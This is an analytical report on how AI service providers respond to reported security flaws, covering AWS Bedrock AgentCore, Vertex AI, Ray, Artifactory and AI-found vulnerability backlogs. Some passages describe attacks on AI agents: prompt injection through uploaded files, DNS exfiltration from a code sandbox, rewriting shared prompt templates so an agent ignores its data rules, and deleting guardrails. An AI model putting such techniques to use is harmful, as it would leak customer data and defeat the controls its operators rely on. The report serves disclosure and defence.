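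From then on the process was fairly ordinary. OpenAI reported the flaws privately, and JFrog released a fix. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. JFrog had protected its cloud customers itself, but customers who ran their own copies had to upgrade. Willison (2026) counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* reported that the two companies had not confirmed which flaws the models used.

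More flaws followed, and JFrog lists 13 Artifactory advisories dated July 27 and another 30 in August, compared with nine in the previous two and a half years. One publicised flaw often leads people to search the same product for others, so the increase doesn't mean that the software suddenly got worse. Customers who ran their own copies still had to keep upgrading. JFrog disclosed a critical login flaw on August 28, and by September 2 the US agency CISA had added it to its list of flaws under attack, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). JFrog had already fixed the affected cloud systems.

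At a larger scale, people can't check and fix flaws as fast as AI models find them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about one in eight. Many reports were recent, so that share should rise. Of the reported flaws, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so the 94% figure can't be applied to the whole list.

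VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, criticised the programme in mid-2026. It argued that Claude's severity ratings were inflated and that Anthropic should publish the measurements behind them. It also estimated that the backlog would take 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the time, about 27 reports a day. From late May to early November Anthropic averaged about 21 a day, while its models kept finding more flaws. The number of unreported candidate flaws has grown from about 21,000 to almost 33,000. Attackers with similar models may find some of them before Anthropic reports them.

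Some of the confirmed flaws are in programs that protect AI providers. ClamAV, the antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on uploads, had serious memory errors. A flaw in runc, which starts containers, let a container image write to the host's files. Another flaw was in Firecracker, which runs the small virtual machines that some providers use as a stronger sandbox. Providers benefit from these discoveries if they install the fixes quickly.

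Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding to show that it knew about the flaw without revealing it. It releases the details later, so that anyone can check that they match the hash. Whether to credit a model or people for a finding is less settled. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a public index, lists four advisories that credit an OpenAI model by name, but many more that name OpenAI's staff or its research team. A person's name is more useful to a maintainer, who may need someone to answer questions.

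The CVE Program is trying to prevent large numbers of poor records. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial that would let AI labs issue identifiers for flaws they find in other people's software. A person must validate each finding, and the lab must contact the supplier first. If the supplier can't issue its own identifiers and nobody else issues one within 72 hours, the lab may do so. JFrog issues its own, so the pilot would not have let OpenAI issue identifiers for the Artifactory flaws. The pilot would matter most for small open-source projects, which are the least able to handle hundreds of reports. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

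## How vendors have responded to reported flaws

After receiving valid reports, AI service providers have variously fixed the flaw, fixed part of it, changed only the documentation, said that the product works as intended, or not replied. AWS changed its response to one report twice.

### Fixes before publication

Google's Vertex AI Workbench lets customers write and run code in a browser. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes how a built-in startup script could leak the access token of anyone who opened a workspace that an attacker had set up. Tenable, a security company, reported the flaw on November 23, 2025, and asked for updates four times before Google confirmed a fix on February 17, 2026. That was 86 days after the report, just within the usual 90-day limit. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2244* (2026), an entry in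 the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, the flaw had existed for about six months and users didn't need to do anything to get the fix. Neither account mentions whether anyone stole tokens in that time.

Google found another flaw itself on September 23, 2025, when it discovered that Vertex AI had sent some answers to the wrong recipients. An internal proxy mishandled one kind of request, so the answer to one request could go to the next instead. The flaw affected Claude and other third-party models but not Google's Gemini. Google Cloud fixed it everywhere within about five days. Although it rated the flaw only medium severity, it published a bulletin with a CVE on October 21.

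Google told customers in the bulletin that they could do nothing to prevent the problem. It wrote only that a "limited amount" of responses had been misrouted, and the bulletin doesn't explain how customers could find out whether theirs were affected.

### Fixes that left a gap

Wiz bypassed SAP's first fix within twelve days. Hugging Face repaired its metadata service in 2024 but evidently missed at least one cluster, which intruders exploited in July 2026.

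A vendor may also deliberately fix only part of a flaw. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running AI agents, runs each session in a small virtual machine with its own metadata service. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that this metadata service gave out an agent's credentials in response to a simple web request. The newer version of Amazon's metadata service first requires a session token, which makes it much harder for an outsider to obtain credentials by tricking an application into fetching an address.

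Unit 42 reported the problem on November 17, 2025. On February 14, 2026, AWS made the newer version the default for new agents and gave customers a way to switch off the old one on existing agents. Existing agents therefore stayed exposed until their owners switched it off. AWS probably wanted to avoid breaking programs that relied on the old version, which is a fair reason, but the decision leaves early customers with the risk.

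### The AgentCore sandbox

AgentCore includes a code interpreter, which runs programs that an agent writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Customers can choose among three network settings. Public mode allows full internet access, VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network, and Sandbox mode was supposed to provide what AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external access."

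The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the sandbox still allowed DNS lookups, which turn a web address into a machine's numeric address. A lookup may reach a server that belongs to the web address's owner, so code in the sandbox could hide data in the name it looked up and receive instructions in the reply.

BeyondTrust reported the flaw on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS asked for a fuller demonstration, which BeyondTrust supplied in October. AWS deployed a fix on November 1, but told BeyondTrust on November 17 that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a better one. Unit 42 reported the same leak that day. On December 23, AWS decided not to fix the flaw and said it would change the documentation instead. It gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

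BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026. AWS stopped the leak on April 15, 226 days after the first report, so the often-repeated account that AWS changed only the documentation is out of date. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports AWS's position in March that the sandbox was working as intended.

AWS argued for leaving the sandbox unchanged because the interpreter needed name lookups to reach S3, Amazon's storage service, and customers who wanted full isolation could choose VPC mode. An attacker also had to get code into the interpreter first, and could then take only what the customer had allowed the interpreter to read.

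BeyondTrust replied that prompt injection, for example through an uploaded file, may make it easy to get code into the sandbox. The later fix also weakens the argument about S3. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala describes an April 26 test in which Sandbox mode could look up Amazon's own addresses and connect to S3 but could no longer look up outside names. AWS was evidently able to block outside lookups without blocking access to S3.

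Gebala also tested VPC mode, the setting that AWS recommended, and found that lookups of outside names still worked unless the customer added a separate filter. AWS offers that filter, and Gebala confirmed that it works. But a customer who moved to VPC mode in the spring and didn't add the filter may now be less protected against this leak than one who stayed in the sandbox. Gebala tested one account in one region and did not send data out this way.

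According to Gebala, the leak got no CVE because AWS classed it as documented behaviour. But the documentation described it only after the researchers had reported it. AWS had scored the flaw at 7.5 out of 10, well above the threshold in its CVE policy.

### Eight attack paths in Bedrock

In March 2026, Eli Shparaga of XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack routes, described eight ways to attack Bedrock in an article for The Hacker News (2026). Each requires the attacker to have a permission in the victim's account.

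| Target | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and answers | Read them, send future ones elsewhere, or delete evidence |
| Company documents that a model draws on | Read them at the source, or steal the credentials Bedrock uses to fetch them |
| Databases that hold the processed documents | Take the keys and gain full control |
| An agent's settings | Rewrite its instructions or attach a harmful tool |
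| Programs that an agent calls | Replace their code |
| Flows (fixed sequences of steps) | Divert data or remove a check |
| Guardrails | Weaken or delete them |
| Shared prompt templates | Add instructions to every application that uses them |

The article includes no reply from AWS and mentions no CVE, and it is unclear whether XM Cyber reported the paths to AWS before publishing. AWS could reasonably argue that several of them can't be patched without removing a necessary feature. For example, an administrator has to be able to delete a guardrail, so an attacker with an administrator's permission can delete one too.

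This answer is weaker when a permission gives more power than its name suggests. According to Shparaga, a person who may edit prompt templates can use them to tell an agent to ignore its rules on personal data, and ordinary monitoring may miss the change because it takes effect without anyone reinstalling the application.

The answer also wrongly assumes that customers chose to grant all these permissions. AWS itself attaches the broad permissions that Elastic found behind Bedrock API keys, and these already open two of the eight paths (logs and guardrails) to someone who steals a key. AWS could fix this by attaching fewer permissions. The other six paths are mostly a reason for customers to review who holds which permissions.

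### The dispute over Ray

Ray is open-source software that divides AI work among a cluster of machines. Its main developer, Anyscale, also sells a hosted version. Bishop Fox, a security company, found that Ray's default settings let anyone who could reach a cluster submit jobs without logging in. A job can be any program, so a stranger could take control of every machine in the cluster. The flaw is CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

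Anyscale fixed four other reported flaws in Ray but refused to treat the missing login as a flaw. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so the missing login gives nothing extra to anyone who can reach the cluster. In Anyscale's view, customers must use controls outside the cluster to keep untrusted machines from reaching it. The company also feared that users would rely on a login and neglect network security, but it promised to add one later as an extra layer of protection.

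Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* reports that the flaw was discovered in August 2023 and that attacks began in September, two months before the CVE was published. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported wide exploitation of what it called ShadowRay, which, according to TechTarget, could expose an organisation's sensitive data and let intruders use its computing power. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes attackers building a self-spreading network of hijacked machines and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000, though not all of these have necessarily been broken into.

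Ray has offered an optional login since version 2.52.0, according to *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* in NVD, the US government's flaw database. In late October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the flaw as disputed.

Anyscale was right that a login alone would not make it safe to put Ray on the open internet. But the SAP case shows what happens when internal services rely entirely on an outer barrier and it fails. Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, suggested a remedy that avoided the danger of false confidence. Ray could block connections from outside its immediate network by default, and customers who needed wider access would have to enable it.

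### Default permissions in Vertex AI

Google runs Ray for customers of Vertex AI. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson reported in *Double Agent* that people with the read-only role "Vertex AI Viewer" could get root access to the main machine of a Ray cluster. Google's console showed them a link to a command window, so they didn't have to exploit anything.

A viewer could obtain the credentials of a service agent from that machine. A service agent is an identity that Google creates so that a service can act on a customer's behalf. The viewer could then use the credentials to read and change stored files and databases in the customer's project. Shparaga and Hasson found a similar problem in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents. Anyone allowed to update an agent could add code that took its service agent's credentials, then use them to read other people's chat sessions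 and stored files.

Google told XM Cyber that both services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything.

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in March, examined the same kind of service agent in Agent Engine. A harmful agent could use the service agent's credentials to read every file in the customer's cloud storage. The credentials also gave access to private repositories where Google kept the containers that run the service. They were labelled for use with Gmail and Google Drive too, but using them there would have required a second permission that Google does not grant by default.

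Google gave Unit 42 a fuller response. It revised its documentation to explain what the service agents do and has since changed how its toolkit deploys agents. It advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions. It also confirmed that the credentials could not alter the containers it runs in production, so an attacker could not have used the credentials to plant code in other customers' agents.

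Google has a reasonable case on agent updates, because a developer who is allowed to deploy an agent's code can run code, and the customer can choose a narrower identity. But permission to update one agent does not suggest permission to read every file in the project. Neither argument covers the viewer's root access, which is even harder to defend. At the end of October 2026, Google Cloud's security bulletins for the platform included nothing about these defaults, and there seems to be no public record of whether Google has changed the viewer's access.

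### What a reasonable customer would have understood

These vendors' arguments depend on customers knowing what they had agreed to. AgentCore customers could not have known, because AWS's description was wrong. A customer who wanted to keep data from leaving would have picked the setting that AWS said had no external access. Unit 42 points out that customers who trusted this description may have given the interpreter wider permissions than they would have in public mode.

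A post on AWS's customer forum shows what people expect from the word "sandbox". In *Bedrock Agents Code Interpreter Execution Environment*, a customer asked whether an older Bedrock feature could leak data from an attached file. The accepted answer was that code in the sandbox had no access to the internet. BeyondTrust later found the same danger in a different product, AgentCore.

The word "viewer" just as clearly means read-only, and few administrators would expect such a role to come with root access. Customers who installed Ray had less excuse, since its documentation warned against using it outside a controlled network, but judging by the number of exposed servers, many people probably never read the warning or didn't act on it. By contrast, hardly anyone would misunderstand the permission to delete a guardrail.

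A vendor may also encourage the setup it warns against. AWS's starter toolkit sets up an agent with one command and creates a role for it. Unit 42 found that this role let an agent read the memory of every other agent in the same account and copy their containers. AWS added a warning to its documentation and told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system." Yet AWS's guide to the toolkit lists "Instant Setup" among the benefits of creating roles automatically. A small team facing a deadline may well keep the automatically created role once its agent works.

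A change to the documentation mainly helps new customers. By late May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* page described Sandbox mode as offering "limited external network access to AWS services," but people who had set up an interpreter the year before had no reason to read the page again. If a vendor documents a risk without changing the product, it should write to existing customers, because they then have to protect themselves.

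AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* automatically checks a customer's settings and marks both Public and Sandbox mode as non-compliant. It helps only customers who turn it on.

### Reports that get no answer

Cases where a vendor never replies are hard to document, because the researcher may simply move on. In the clearest case among AI services, several providers never answered McDonald and Bar Or about the leak they had found in encrypted replies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) cite an earlier example in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Boucher and colleagues had found that invisible characters in a text could mislead commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

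*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) measured responses to 53 flaws in MCP servers, small programs that connect AI models to tools and data. Maintainers gave 33 reports high priority and eight low priority, answered nine without fixing the flaw, and ignored three (5.7%). Fixes took 37 days on average, and the unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. The study counted only publicly reported flaws, so it would have missed private reports that got no answer.

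### Eleven cases compared

The table combines cases from the whole field. "Unknown" means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | CVE | Were customers told? | How was exploitation ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, missing login | Unknown; found August 2023 | Not by default; optional login later | CVE-2023-48022 (disputed) | Yes, in a blog post | It wasn't; attackers used the flaw |
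| Replicate, shared queue | January 2024 | February 20, 2024 | Unknown | Yes, in a public post | Replicate found no evidence of it |
| SAP AI Core | January 25, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | Unknown | Yes, on SAP's website | Wiz stated that no customer data was compromised; method unknown |
| Hugging Face, model hosting | Unknown | By April 2024, incompletely | Unknown | Yes, in a public statement | Unknown |
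| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | September 1, 2024 | September 26, 2024, incompletely | CVE-2024-0132 | Yes; they had to update | Unknown |
| Leak in encrypted replies | From June 2025 | August to October 2025 at four providers | Unknown | Yes by Microsoft; others unknown | It can't be; eavesdropping leaves no trace |
| AgentCore sandbox | September 1, 2025 | April 15, 2026 | None | Through changed documentation | Unknown |
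| Vertex AI, misrouted answers | Google found it on September 23, 2025 | September 28, 2025 | CVE-2025-11915 | Yes, in a bulletin | No attack needed; answers went astray by accident |
| Vertex AI Workbench | November 23, 2025 | By February 17, 2026 | CVE-2026-2244 | Yes, in the CVE record | Unknown |
| Vertex AI, viewer's root access | Unknown | Unknown | None known | By the researchers; Google unknown | Unknown |
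| Transformers, configuration file | About late February 2026 | March 4, 2026 | CVE-2026-4372 | One line in the release notes; CVE in May | Unknown |

Repair times ranged from five days, for the fault that Google found itself, to 226 days, for the sandbox that AWS had at first declined to fix. The vendors can move fast, and the longest delay came from a disagreement over whether the sandbox needed repair.

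The last column is the weakest because Replicate and SAP are the only vendors for which anyone has publicly said that a search found nothing or that customers' data was safe, and neither case comes with a full account of the search. Other vendors may have checked their logs thoroughly without publishing the results, but customers can't tell whether a vendor looked and found nothing, never looked, or had already deleted its logs.

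Whether a vendor issued a CVE is also a poor guide to how serious a flaw was. Google issued one for a flaw it rated medium, while AWS issued none for a leak it scored at 7.5.

The table can't show how often vendors respond well. Most of these cases are public because the researcher and the vendor agreed to publish, and a few because the researcher was unhappy with the vendor's response. The table leaves out flaws that vendors fixed quietly or that confidentiality agreements cover. Google has several rows partly because researchers study its platform closely and Google publishes bulletins. A provider with no rows could be very secure, or nobody may have tested it.

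### Surveys of policies and repair times

Piao and colleagues avoided this selection problem by starting from a list of companies. They took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research firm Gartner and looked for a way to report a flaw to each. They found no way to do so for 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI.

Policies that addressed AI usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and prompt injection (71%), but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations, in which a model states something false (17%). Vendors generally added such rules after academic researchers had described the same problems or real incidents had exposed them.

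The researchers sorted the vendors into three groups: 46 that explained which AI reports they wanted, 115 that accepted reports but didn't mention AI, and 103 that rejected AI reports or had no channel. Judging by the totals, nearly all of the last group had no channel, so outright refusal seems to be rare. Young companies may not have set one up yet, and an email address and a page of rules would largely fix that.

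However, a policy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. AWS has a detailed policy and acknowledged BeyondTrust's report within a day, but took more than seven months to stop the leak. Nobody seems to have measured how long AI service providers as a group take to fix flaws that outsiders report.

The closest figures cover software in general. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models have changed the search for software flaws, found in November that the time from report to fix had not shifted noticeably. It uses data from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates. Vendors have so far kept meeting that deadline.

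Outside maintainers fix a much smaller share of the flaws reported to them in large batches, only 5 to 26%. In one such project, Patch the Planet, maintainers had fixed 506 of 2,118 reported flaws. Fix rates were similarly low before language models, so AI did not create the problem. AI providers run a lot of this software and may have to repair their own copies while they wait for an official fix.

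*SoK* also found that the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack had not noticeably shortened, which seems to weaken Project Zero's case for shorter deadlines. But the measurement relies on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which includes a flaw only once there is reliable evidence of an attack, so it would miss quicker attacks that nobody has confirmed.
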